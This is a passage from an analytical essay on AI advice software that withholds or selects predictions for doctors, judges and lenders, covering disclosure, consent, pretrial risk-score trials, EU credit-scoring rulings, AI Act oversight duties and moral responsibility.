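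Even a nudge that people fully understand may not respect their autonomy. If it still works, its designer wasn't relying on secrecy, which answers the charge of hidden influence. But people may know about an influence and still be unable to resist it. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that the original default may have changed how people thought about the choice, making the default seem more reasonable. An observer couldn't tell whether people had come to agree with it for good reasons.

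These studies also measure whether people still go along with the nudge, whereas an advice policy has to lead to correct decisions. The results from clinicians show that software can disclose what it is doing and still influence people, pushing some of them towards the wrong decision.

### Five things software can disclose

Michaelsen distinguishes telling the public that nudges are used from pointing out each nudge to the person it affects. Advice software allows finer distinctions, for example when a hospital's software predicts the chance of pneumonia and hides some of its predictions.

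| What the hospital discloses | What a doctor might read |
|---|---|
| That a policy exists | "This software doesn't show every prediction." |
| The objective | "It hides predictions to reduce wrong diagnoses. It counts a missed illness as three times as bad as a false alarm." |
| The rule | "It hides predictions between 30% and 70%." |
| That it is withholding advice now | "There is a hidden prediction for this patient." |
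| The advice itself, on request | "Click to see the hidden prediction." |

Telling doctors that the software withholds some advice corrects the assumption that it reports everything it finds. A doctor who knows this can ask for a second opinion, or ask the hospital why the software does it. Disclosure probably reduces accuracy only slightly, though some doctors may start to wonder about every case where the software gives no advice.

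Doctors need to know the policy's objective, including any penalty it assigns to interrupting them, to judge whether it serves their patients and to object if it doesn't. A hospital that wants correct diagnoses and a company that wants more scans could both truthfully say that their software "selects relevant predictions". Evidence on nudges suggests that stating a nudge's purpose needn't weaken its effect, but a vague purpose such as "better care" gives doctors almost nothing to evaluate.

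A doctor who knows the rule can interpret a blank correctly, but can also infer some of the hidden information. Under the rule in the table, a blank means that the prediction is between 30% and 70%. If doctors misuse uncertain predictions, they might misuse this range too. When a rule uses a doctor's first answer, a doctor who wants to see the advice could enter a false first answer to trigger it. Rules that depend on a reliance model are hard to explain, and most doctors would dislike being told that the software hid a prediction because the model predicted they would misjudge it.

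Telling doctors each time the AI holds back gives them information they can act on for that patient. The study of clinicians suggests that such notices may also lead to missed treatments, though the notice in that study gave little information. "The model defers to you" doesn't explain why, and might sound like a compliment to the doctor's judgement. A message such as "the model is unreliable for pneumonia in this patient and could be wrong in either direction" might work better, but it needs testing.

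Letting doctors see hidden advice on request gives them the most autonomy, because the software then decides only what they see first. It may also reduce accuracy the most. In the earlier experiment with emails, people followed advice more often when they had asked for it, so a doctor who requests a bad prediction may be especially likely to accept it. In the study of clinicians, 90% of the hidden predictions were wrong. A hospital could reduce this risk by asking doctors to record their own diagnosis first and by showing them how often the model has been right on similar patients.

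Disclosing the policy and its objective therefore has little downside, and there is no good reason to keep them secret. Whether to announce each withheld prediction should depend on trials that compare notices with silent withholding and count missed illnesses separately from false alarms. Hospitals that decide against the notices should still let doctors look up what the software withheld.

### Who has to agree

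Withholding AI advice from a doctor affects both the doctor and the patient, and neither can consent for the other. The doctor can agree to let software manage what advice she sees and learn from her past decisions, but she can't waive the patient's interest in knowing about the policy. The patient can agree to treatment by a doctor who works under such a policy, but that doesn't entitle the hospital to model the doctor's behavior.

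Varshney (2020), in *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, draws on biomedical ethics, in which respecting autonomy means giving people the information they need to make their own decisions as well as not controlling them. In his view, physicians violate that duty if they use AI treatment recommendations without telling their patients. American law seems to require less. In a 2020 article that Varshney cites, the legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen concluded that doctors generally wouldn't be liable for failing to mention AI that contributed to a recommendation. He saw possible exceptions, such as when the patient asks about it or when the AI is used to save money.

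When an AI withholds a prediction from a doctor, the doctor can't answer a patient who asks whether the AI found anything. If patients have a right to that answer, somebody has to be able to look it up. A hospital could keep every hidden prediction in the patient's record and release it on request, at least once the doctor has made a diagnosis.

Asking for consent may be impossible in high-stakes cases. Many patients with acute respiratory failure are too ill to discuss how software selects its predictions, and a lender or court can't let each loan applicant or defendant choose the advice policy that suits them best. In these cases, public rules and a real chance to contest the decision can protect people better than a signed consent form would.

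### Consent in advance

Clinicians can consent to an AI silently withholding advice only in general terms and in advance, because asking about a particular case would reveal that there is something to withhold. If software asked a doctor, "May I hide the pneumonia prediction for this patient?", she would learn that a prediction exists.

Research participants often agree to have some information withheld. Jabbour and colleagues told participants that some details of the study's purpose would be withheld to avoid biasing their answers. The participants agreed without knowing which details, and could stop at any time. Someone who agrees on these terms hasn't been treated paternalistically.

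A general agreement covers only what the person had reason to expect. A doctor who agreed to let the software withhold predictions to make diagnoses more accurate hasn't agreed to let it withhold them to reduce the number of scans. If the developer changes the objective in an update, the hospital should ask doctors for consent again. The agreement should also specify which kinds of prediction the software may withhold, how doctors can see them later, and how they can withdraw.

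The last condition is hard to meet at work. Varshney observes that users of online services often face a "take it or leave it" choice, which he doesn't regard as informed consent. A hospital doctor may face the same choice with more at stake if refusing the software means losing her job. Her signature on a staff policy would then show that she knew about the software, but not that she freely agreed to it.

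Employers don't need each doctor's consent for every rule. Radiologists in the German screening programme read scans independently because the programme requires it. A hospital can defend a policy of withholding AI advice in the same way, if the policy helps patients and if doctors can challenge it. The justification is then the evidence that patients benefit, and the hospital shouldn't present the policy as something the doctors chose.

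Individual consent matters more for the records behind a reliance model, because an employer could use a doctor's recorded mistakes and rejected advice to decide her pay or dismiss her. She can't reasonably refuse every safety measure at work, but she can object if her hospital disciplines her using records it collected to improve its software. Fear of such uses could also make the model less accurate, because a doctor who expects to be judged on her record has a reason to accept advice she doubts.

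## Pretrial risk scores and whose aims the advice serves

Like the doctor who worries about her record, an American judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial may have a personal reason to follow advice. If the judge overrules a warning and the defendant then commits a crime, the mistake is public. In medicine, it was mostly clear that good advice led to a correct diagnosis, but in bail decisions the judge, the court system, the software's developer, the defendant and the law may all have different aims for the advice.

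### What the judge decides

Soon after an arrest, a judge sets the terms on which the person can go home until the trial. The judge can accept a promise to return or set cash bail, a sum the person must pay to leave jail. Many courts give judges a score that estimates how likely the person is to miss a court date or commit a new crime.

Kosuke Imai, James Greiner and colleagues tested one such score, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), with judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, and describe the trial in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). The PSA rates the risk that a defendant will miss court and the risk that they will commit a new crime, each on a six-point scale, and gives a yes-or-no warning about violent crime. It doesn't use race or gender. A separate set of rules combines the ratings with other considerations into a recommendation, which the judge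 can accept, modify or ignore.

The judge must also weigh things the PSA leaves out. Wisconsin law requires the judge to consider the defendant's ties to the community, and the judge reads a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. All three ratings concern harm that may follow from release, not harm from detention, such as losing a job.

The trial assigned cases for 30 months between 2017 and 2019. A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, so whether the judge saw the PSA was effectively random. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) summarizes the trial as finding that judges with the PSA were generally more lenient towards women and much stricter towards men it rated as risky. The PSA ignores gender, so the difference probably reflects how judges used it.

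It is hard to say whether these decisions were better. If a defendant stays in jail, nobody learns whether they would have returned to court, so needless detentions can't be identified. Anyone who counts only the visible mistakes will favour tools that make judges stricter. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a later analysis of the trial, compares judges alone, judges with the PSA, and the PSA's own recommendations. Any such comparison depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

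The measured effect also depends on which judges take part. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate judges who respond more or less strongly to the score, and checks how the estimated effect changes. *Triage Score* (2026) draws on a newer trial of the PSA in four Utah counties, where judges decided from paper files. The researchers could see everything the judges saw, so no courtroom event unknown to them could have influenced a decision.

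### What a recommendation added in Kentucky

A change in Kentucky's law made it possible to separate the effect of a score from the effect of a recommendation. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) studies about 131,000 bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013. Throughout that time, a court officer phoned the judge with details of each case, including whether a 24-point checklist rated the defendant low-risk (0 to 5 points), moderate-risk (6 to 13) or high-risk (14 or more). From June 2011, the law also recommended release without payment for everyone rated low or moderate. Judges could override it by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

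The recommendation gave judges no new information about a defendant, because the rating was already available. Yet release without payment rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%, for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants relative to high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. Albright also compared defendants just below and just above the 14-point cut-off, before and after the change. At the cut-off, the recommendation raised release without payment by 7.6 points, from 16%. The law also required judges to consider the rating, which some may have ignored before. Allowing for this lowers her estimate to 6.2 points.

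Albright attributes this to the recommendation letting judges who followed it shift blame to the legislature if a released defendant commits a crime.

The Intercept (2020) reports that Megan Stevenson, a law professor who had studied the same reform, found a 13-point rise in release without bail in the first months, but more than half of the gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Albright's data end in 2013, so the two findings are compatible. A reliance model fitted to the first two years would have overestimated how closely judges followed the recommendation later.

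Kentucky changed the law because the number of people behind bars had grown, and by that measure the recommendation worked for a time. The score ranked defendants by risk, but the state had to decide how many to release. The recommendation was to release 90% of defendants without payment, although judges had been releasing only 32% that way. Albright calculates that a cut-off matching the judges' existing practice would have been 4 points instead of 14.

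But the reform widened a racial gap. Black defendants gained less from the same recommendation than white defendants with the same score, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants responded to it less.

### When overruling the advice is costly

McLaughlin and Spiess model a judge who wants to make good decisions but faces an extra personal penalty for mistakes made by going against the recommendation. The penalty could be an audit or a public outcry. It could also be psychological, because people who treat the recommendation as the default and feel losses more strongly than gains behave the same way.

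Let *d* be the cost of a needless detention and *f* the cost of a false release, meaning the release of someone who then misses court or commits a crime. Let *e* be the extra cost to the judge of a false release when the software recommended detention. The judge releases people up to this level of risk:

highest risk accepted = *d* / (*d* + *f* + *e*)

If *d* and *f* are both 1 and *e* is 0, the judge accepts risks of up to 50%. If *e* is also 1, she accepts only risks of up to one third after a recommendation to detain. She then detains someone whose risk she puts at 40%, although release would be better if she weighed only the two kinds of mistake.

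She is over-responding to the advice. The recommendation may have rightly raised her estimate of the risk, but the extra cost also lowers the risk she will accept, and that change has nothing to do with the defendant. As *e* grows, she overrules the software only when she is certain, so any weaker evidence from the case file goes unused. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a recommendation can then be worse than none. This is consistent with Blackwell's result because the advice changes what the judge wants to avoid as well as what she believes.

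One remedy is to hide the score when the software is least certain which decision is right. In a version of one of their examples, a defendant's risk is the average of two numbers, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The software knows one number and the judge learns the other. The costs are all 1, as above, and the judge treats any estimate above 50% as a recommendation to detain. If the software hides its estimate, she assumes its number is 50.

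| | Software's number is 60 (estimated risk 55%) | Software's number is 90 (estimated risk 70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of such defendants she should release | 40% | 10% |
| Share she releases if she sees the estimate | 7% | 0% |
| Share she releases if the software hides it | 50% | 50% |

Hiding the 55% estimate leads to 10 wrong decisions per 100 such defendants, compared with 33 if she sees it. Hiding the 70% estimate leads to 40 wrong decisions, compared with 10 if she sees it. An estimate near 50% gives little reason to prefer either decision, but showing one just above 50% does the full extra harm. The German breast-screening software, which gives no assessment of scans in the middle range, fits this pattern. Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee (2020), in *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool*, propose a similar tool for bail, which would state its error rate with every prediction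 and leave the decision to the judge when the prediction is too uncertain.

Hiding scores in this way is steering, because which scores are hidden depends on a forecast of how much the judge fears blame. If the court created that fear by auditing judges for overruling the software, ending the audits may be a better option. Judges could then see every score without that fear distorting their decisions.

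McLaughlin and Spiess note that pressure to follow a recommendation may also improve decisions by the designer's standard when the judge's aims already differ from the designer's. Judges get blamed for false releases but seldom for needless detentions, so they may start out too strict. Kentucky's recommendation to release may have worked this way, by reducing the blame that judges expected for leniency.

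### Advice built around what people already know

Software can also take a person's knowledge into account when choosing what to recommend. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) tested this in an online hiring game with 1,083 participants. Participants decided whether to hire each of 25 fictional applicants and could win $2 if one randomly chosen decision was right. They saw the job each applicant wanted, while the software had only the applicant's personality type. Every engineering applicant was good, as were 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants. An ideal reasoner with either piece of information alone would be right 76% of the time.

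The "predictive" software recommended hiring if at least half of all applicants of that type were good. The "complementary" software left engineers out of the calculation, because participants already knew to hire them, and recommended the best decision about the remaining applicants. The two versions gave different recommendations for only one of the five types. Two other versions made no recommendation for some types.

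| Advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Predictive | 76.2% |
| Predictive, with some silence | 78.8% |
| Complementary | 81.6% |
| Complementary, with some silence | 80.1% |

The complementary software gave wrong advice about some engineers, and it succeeded because participants often overruled that advice. An ideal reasoner would have done best with the last version in the table, making one mistake in 25, but real participants did about as well with the simpler complementary advice.

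By the earlier test, the complementary advice is steering, since the software chose it by predicting which advice people would ignore. But the rule wasn't hidden, because participants read an explanation of it and could look at it during every decision. The advantage of complementary advice was clear only among people who answered every question about their software correctly, 585 of the 961 who received advice.

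In court, this approach would mean looking for groups of defendants about whom judges are often wrong, and recommending the opposite of what judges usually decide for them. Like Noti and Chen's policy, it would concentrate on cases where the decision-maker needs help. McLaughlin and Spiess show that such a rule gives the best guaranteed result if, among other conditions, people are at least as likely to accept advice when they are wrong as when they are right. But the rule requires knowing what detained defendants would have done if released, which courts can't observe.

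### One reliance model and two opposite policies

Suppose researchers had a reliance model that perfectly predicted how one judge responds to advice. The software can warn her about 100 defendants she would otherwise release, 30 of whom would miss court or commit a crime. A warning would make her detain 18 of those 30, but also 28 of the 70 who would do neither. The software can also reassure her about 100 defendants she would otherwise detain, 60 of whom would neither miss court nor commit a crime if released. Reassurance would make her release 30 of those 60, along with 16 of the other 40.

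| | Warn a judge who would release | Reassure a judge who would detain |
|---|---|---|
| False releases | 18 fewer | 16 more |
| Needless detentions | 28 more | 30 fewer |
| Net benefit if both mistakes count equally | 28 × −1 + 18 = −10 | 30 − 16 = +14 |
| Net benefit if a false release counts three times as much | 3 × 18 − 28 = +26 | 30 − 3 × 16 = −18 |

If both mistakes count equally, the best policy is to hide the warnings and show the reassurance. If a false release counts as three times as bad, the best policy is the reverse, even though the defendants, the judge and the reliance model are the same. More data would improve the predictions, but it couldn't show which weighting is right.

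### Who should set the weight

One obvious option is for the advice to serve the judge's aims, because she signs the order and has read the file. When judges depart from a score, they may be applying different values rather than making a mistake. McLaughlin and Spiess cite work by Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac in which judges were less willing to accept harsh recommendations for young defendants, perhaps because sentencing has long treated youth as a reason for leniency. But judges also have an interest in protecting themselves. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) examines how their concerns about legitimacy affect their use of pretrial scores. Software that served all of a judge's aims would help her avoid blame, even if that meant detaining people who should be released.

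A court system or legislature can look at all the cases together and try to treat similar defendants alike. It also has to manage budgets and crowded jails, and it may start to value compliance for its own sake. DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues, in *The Intuitive-Override Model*, openly describe their subject as "nudging judges" toward risk assessment tools. If a court judges a tool by how often judges follow it, it counts even a well-reasoned override as a failure.

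Developers know where their software is unreliable, which is a good reason to consult them about when it should give no advice, but they have a much weaker claim to decide how much weight to give a defendant's freedom. A company that sells a score has an interest in courts using it, and may fear a mistaken release that draws publicity more than a needless detention that nobody notices. Even a developer with no commercial interest makes value judgements, for example by choosing to predict missed court dates rather than lost jobs.

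The defendant has the most at stake. Albright notes that pretrial detention affects later outcomes, including the likelihood of conviction. But nearly every defendant wants to go home, so software that served only defendants would recommend releasing everyone. Defendants' interests make more sense as a limit on everyone else's aims, for example through a right to know what the software showed or withheld and to dispute it. Kentucky would have to make some changes to provide that right, because judges there usually set bail by phone without the defendant present.

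The law has the strongest claim to set the advice's aim, because it binds the others and people can change it openly. Albright describes the law's aim as the lowest bail that will ensure court appearance and public safety. This puts the burden on those who want detention, but it leaves open how many needless detentions are as bad as one false release. The law also limits how judges reach their decisions. *Judging Risk* describes a case in which a federal judge found that local judges in Harris County, Texas, had departed from release recommendations as much as 66% of the time. An appeals court upheld the ruling that the county's cash-bail system violated due process, because individual decisions were arbitrary in practice. But judges who always followed a score would ignore facts that statutes like Wisconsin's tell them to consider.

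A legislature or a court should therefore set the weight publicly, in keeping with the law's aim, and the software should show it to the judge. She can then tell whether she disagrees with the recommendation because she assesses the defendant differently or because she takes a different view of how bad a mistake would be. Kentucky's reform partly met this standard, since a published law contained the recommendation and a judge could override it in a few words.

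## Credit scores, human sign-off and responsibility for the decision

An American judge who follows a risk score still signs the order, so the law treats the decision as hers. European courts have had to ask whether signing is enough to make a decision the signer's own when the signer almost always follows the score.

### The SCHUFA case

*OQ v Land Hessen*, decided by the Court of Justice of the EU in 2023, arose after a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ. The lender had received a negative report about her from SCHUFA, a private German company that sells information on people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA calculates how likely a person is to do something in future, such as repay a loan, by comparing them with groups of people who have similar characteristics. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score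 and outlined its method, but refused to say which facts went into the score or how much each one counted, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected her complaint in 2020. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice how to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 prohibits decisions made solely by automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, people have at least the right to ask for a human to intervene,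 to give their view and to contest the decision.

If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not have obtained an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have owed her one, because it would not have made a decision. The lender might have owed her one but could not have provided it, because lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. The Court called this a gap in legal protection. In December 2023 it held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

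The holding rests on the Wiesbaden court's finding that when a consumer applies for a loan, a low score leads the bank to refuse "in almost all cases". Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counts as a decision because of this factual finding. In the terms used in earlier sections, whether the score is a decision depends on the lender's reliance on it, not on who signs the refusal.

### Proving that the score decided

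The Court of Justice left national courts to determine how strongly lenders draw on scores, and German courts disagree about how to do this, as PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes. A court in Leipzig thought it enough that a score might determine the outcome. Courts in Bamberg and Bayreuth awarded applicants €1,000 and €3,000 respectively. In LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the judges presumed that a score strongly influences a lender who pays for it, unless someone proves otherwise. SCHUFA said it would appeal all three rulings. The higher regional courts in Nuremberg and Munich require proof that the score determined the particular refusal.

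The Nuremberg case shows how hard it is to prove that a lender's refusal depended on a credit score. A credit agency had told three banks that a man had a 1.93% or 3.92% chance of meeting his obligations. He sued over refusals by two lenders, but the agency had also reported that he had missed payments and was listed in the public register of debtors. The judges said in *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (OLG Nürnberg, 2025) that banks would usually refuse credit for those reasons alone. They also said that lenders consider income and assets, which the agency knew nothing about, and that they intended to dismiss his appeal.

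Researchers who measure reliance face the same problem when a person and the AI agree. Applicants with low scores usually have poor payment records too, so a bank that turned all of them down might have been responding only to the records. Telling the two apart would require comparing loan officers who saw the score with others who didn't, and no applicant can arrange that. The Nuremberg judges put the burden of proof on the applicant anyway. They excused the agency from explaining how lenders use its scores, because it doesn't know how the banks make their decisions either. The OQ ruling closed the gap in explanations, but on this view applicants still have no way to prove that a bank relied on the score.

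A company that uses a reliance model could not easily claim that it doesn't know how lenders use its advice, because it needs records of how their staff have responded to past advice. If its objective rewards acceptance, the software succeeds when lenders follow the advice, and under the SCHUFA ruling that is what turns the advice into a decision. The company's claim that somebody else decided therefore gets weaker as the software gets better at steering loan officers.

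OLG Nürnberg also considered how much a person has to do for a decision to count as human. The person must take responsibility for the substance of the decision and have the information and skill to do so; formal involvement isn't enough. But the court accepted that it is enough to pick out the implausible results and let the rest through. On that standard, if a loan officer receives 200 automated results a day and stops only the two that look absurd, all 200 count as human decisions.

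Lawmakers may settle some of this. The Wiesbaden court doubted that the existing German provision could authorize scoring, since it covers only the use of scores, not their creation. The German government therefore proposed a new section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, which by February 2026 was part of a draft consumer credit bill. Bitkom (2026), a digital industry association, welcomed the aim but said the text still failed to provide legal certainty, and objected in particular to a complete ban on using address data.

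### What an explanation has to contain

In a second case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK asked how the company had assessed her, and it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the judgment of the Court of Justice of the EU, the information she received, including a score, showed very good credit standing, although the actual assessment had rated her unable to afford the contract.

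The Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarizes the ruling of February 2025, which requires the company to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, for example that they would have been approved with one fewer missed payment. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. If the company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. A national law can't exclude such explanations as a general rule just because they would reveal a trade secret.

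The word "actually" matters for software that, like Li and Yin's, chooses explanations by their effect on people's decisions. A lender that gave rejected applicants reasons chosen to discourage complaints would fail this test even if each statement about their finances were true.

The right to an explanation applies only if there is an automated decision. VwGH (2026), Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, rejected the view that the mere possibility of one is enough. This is a problem if software calculates a score and then withholds it from the loan officer, because the officer appears to have decided alone and the applicant may have no right to ask about the score. Yet if officers know that the software usually shows them the scores of good applicants, they may treat a missing score as a reason to refuse, and the software will still have influenced the decision.

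### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, along with many medical devices that use AI. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Another article requires the organizations that use them, such as banks and hospitals, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties don't apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety law.

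Article 14 of the EU AI Act lists what human overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. It doesn't mention withheld advice, though withholding advice makes several of these things harder to do.

| What the overseer must be able to do | The difficulty when software withholds advice |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when something goes wrong | A wrong prediction that nobody sees can't alert anyone to a fault |
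| Remain aware of automation bias | The person may also rely too much on silence |
| Interpret the output correctly | The person has to know what a blank means |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output | Nobody can reverse a prediction they don't know about |
| Intervene or stop the system | Stopping it may not reveal what it has already withheld |

A developer could reply that withholding advice is itself a form of oversight. If radiologists do worse with uncertain predictions, hiding them protects patients from automation bias better than a warning would. Article 14's phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" leaves room for this argument. But a hidden policy that manages its users reverses the article's purpose, which is to let people control the system.

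It is probably best for different people to make the decisions and oversee the policy. A radiologist could read scans under a policy that withholds some predictions, while a colleague who makes no diagnoses under it sees every prediction and checks what it withholds. Article 14 doesn't require the overseer to be the person who signs the decision. The colleague would need the authority to change or suspend the policy and enough time to look at individual cases.

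Even an overseer who sees everything may not know when to intervene. Buijsman and colleagues point out that other complex machines have recognizable signs of failure. Radiologists know that a scan will be inaccurate if the patient breathes at the wrong moment, and pilots train for cockpit warning lights. AI systems usually fail without such signs. The skills needed to catch their mistakes may also fade. In one study they cite, financial professionals reported that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about customers and became less able to work without it.

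Ben Green makes a broader criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and concluded that people generally can't do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies do harm by making it seem acceptable to use flawed algorithms and by letting agencies and vendors shift responsibility to front-line staff. He proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all, produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit both to public review.

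The experiments in earlier sections mostly support Green's doubts about human ability. Telling people that an AI was overconfident didn't improve their final decisions, so Article 14's requirement to "remain aware" of automation bias seems unlikely to achieve much on its own. Well-designed oversight can still work. For example, Germany's breast-screening alerts led radiologists to find cancers they had just missed. Green's demand for evidence seems right in both cases, and it applies equally to a policy that withholds advice.

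### Control, knowledge and blame

Philosophers commonly hold that people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they meet two conditions, which go back to Aristotle. The control condition requires that they could influence what happened and weren't forced to act. The knowledge condition requires that they knew what they were doing and what might follow, or should have known.

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that machines that learn can leave nobody responsible for what they do. The manufacturer or operator of an ordinary machine is responsible for it because they can foresee and control its behaviour. If a machine changes its behaviour as it learns from new data, they no longer can, and it would be unfair to blame them for what it does. Matthias thought society must either stop using such machines or accept a gap in responsibility.

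The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that human operators will be wrongly blamed when automated systems fail. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame, which protects the system and its makers. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators believed the valve was shut, and they received much of the blame.

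*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions for people to stay responsible for what a system does. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons. The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the reasons that matter to the people responsible for it. The second, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible. A system could meet both conditions without a person approving each action, and could fail them even with that approval, so human sign-off is neither necessary nor sufficient.

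### A correct warning that the doctor never saw

Suppose a patient is bleeding in the brain, but a radiologist reads the head scan as normal. The hospital's software estimated a 60% chance of bleeding but didn't show the radiologist this estimate, because its reliance model predicted that she would use estimates in this range badly. When the hospital tested this policy, radiologists missed 20 bleeds on 1,000 scans for which the software withheld an estimate, compared with 30 when they saw the estimates. This patient is one of the 20, and the radiologist would have caught the bleed if she had seen the estimate.

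The radiologist controlled the diagnosis but not the display, and she didn't know that the warning existed. She is to blame only if a careful radiologist working without software would have seen the bleed. In that case, her mistake is a poor reading, which would have been just as bad in a hospital with no AI. Blaming her for missing the warning would make her a crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a part of the system she didn't control.

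The hospital is responsible for the policy's results because it chose the rule and could foresee that it would hide some correct warnings. This is true even though the case looks like Matthias's responsibility gap, since nobody at the hospital could have foreseen that the software would withhold this particular warning. Being responsible for the results doesn't necessarily make the hospital to blame for them. If a sound trial shows that the rule prevents ten missed bleeds in every 1,000 scans, choosing it is reasonable. The hospital still owes this patient an explanation and perhaps compensation, because a policy that helped others harmed this patient.

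The hospital's more serious mistake came after the radiologist recorded her finding. The trial justified hiding the software's estimate while she was reading the scan, when it might have misled her, but not after she had written "normal", which the 60% estimate contradicted. The hospital could then have sent the scan to a second radiologist, and the patient would have had a good chance of prompt treatment. A hospital that withholds advice to prevent mistakes needs some way to catch the mistakes that withholding it causes.

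The designer's share of the responsibility depends on what it knew and told the hospital. If it fitted its reliance model to doctors elsewhere without saying so, or changed the objective in an update from fewer missed bleeds to fewer follow-up scans, it would deserve the most blame. But a hospital that never asked what the objective was would share that blame. The designer may also have understood the model, and the hospital its patients, without anyone understanding how the model would work with those patients. Both would have done their own jobs adequately, but the tracing condition would still fail, and the hospital should not have switched the policy on.

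### Should the doctor have asked?

One might object that professionals have a duty to find out what they don't know. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith discussed a doctor who injures a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen, unaware of the danger only because he failed to read the latest medical journal. His ignorance doesn't excuse him if he is to blame for it. By the same argument, a radiologist who uses advice software should find out whether it hides anything, and look at what it hides.

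The comparison holds only if the radiologist had a reason to look and a way to do it. The doctor in Smith's example knew that journals report new dangers and could have opened one. A radiologist whose hospital never mentioned the policy had neither. The Court reasoned similarly in the SCHUFA ruling when it put the duty to explain on the company that had the information and not on the lender that lacked it.

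The objection is stronger if the hospital has told her about the policy and lets her see hidden estimates on request. She should then ask whenever she has real doubts about a scan, and if she had doubts about this one and didn't ask, she is partly to blame. But she can't have a duty to ask every time, because asking every time would defeat a policy the hospital adopted for its patients' benefit. In this case she was confident and had no sign that this scan was different. She does have a duty to ask how the policy performs, and to object if the hospital can't tell her. But consenting to the policy doesn't make her responsible for warnings she had no way of knowing about.

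### What mock jurors think

Courts may divide blame differently. Two American studies asked members of the public to act as jurors in a malpractice case about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports on the first, which had more than 1,300 participants. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the second, which had 282 participants and was published in March 2026.

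| What the jurors learned | Jurors who found against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| First study: no mention of AI | 56% |
| First study: the AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| First study: the AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| First study: the AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |
| Second study: the AI flagged the scan, and the radiologist then read it once | Nearly 75% |
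| Second study: the radiologist read it before and after seeing the AI's flag | 53% |

A radiologist who misses a bleed that an AI has found looks considerably worse than one who worked alone. The second study suggests that jurors care about how the radiologist reached the decision, since the outcome was the same in both versions. The German screening programme also has radiologists read the scan without the AI before they see its alerts. The cases were hypothetical, and real jurors hear from witnesses and deliberate together.

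The penalty may not be limited to American juries. German judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how reasonable it was for a doctor to have accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a chemotherapy dose. The patient was harmed in every version.

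| | American adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Rejected advice to give the standard dose | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Accepted advice to give a nonstandard dose | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Rejected advice to give a nonstandard dose | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |

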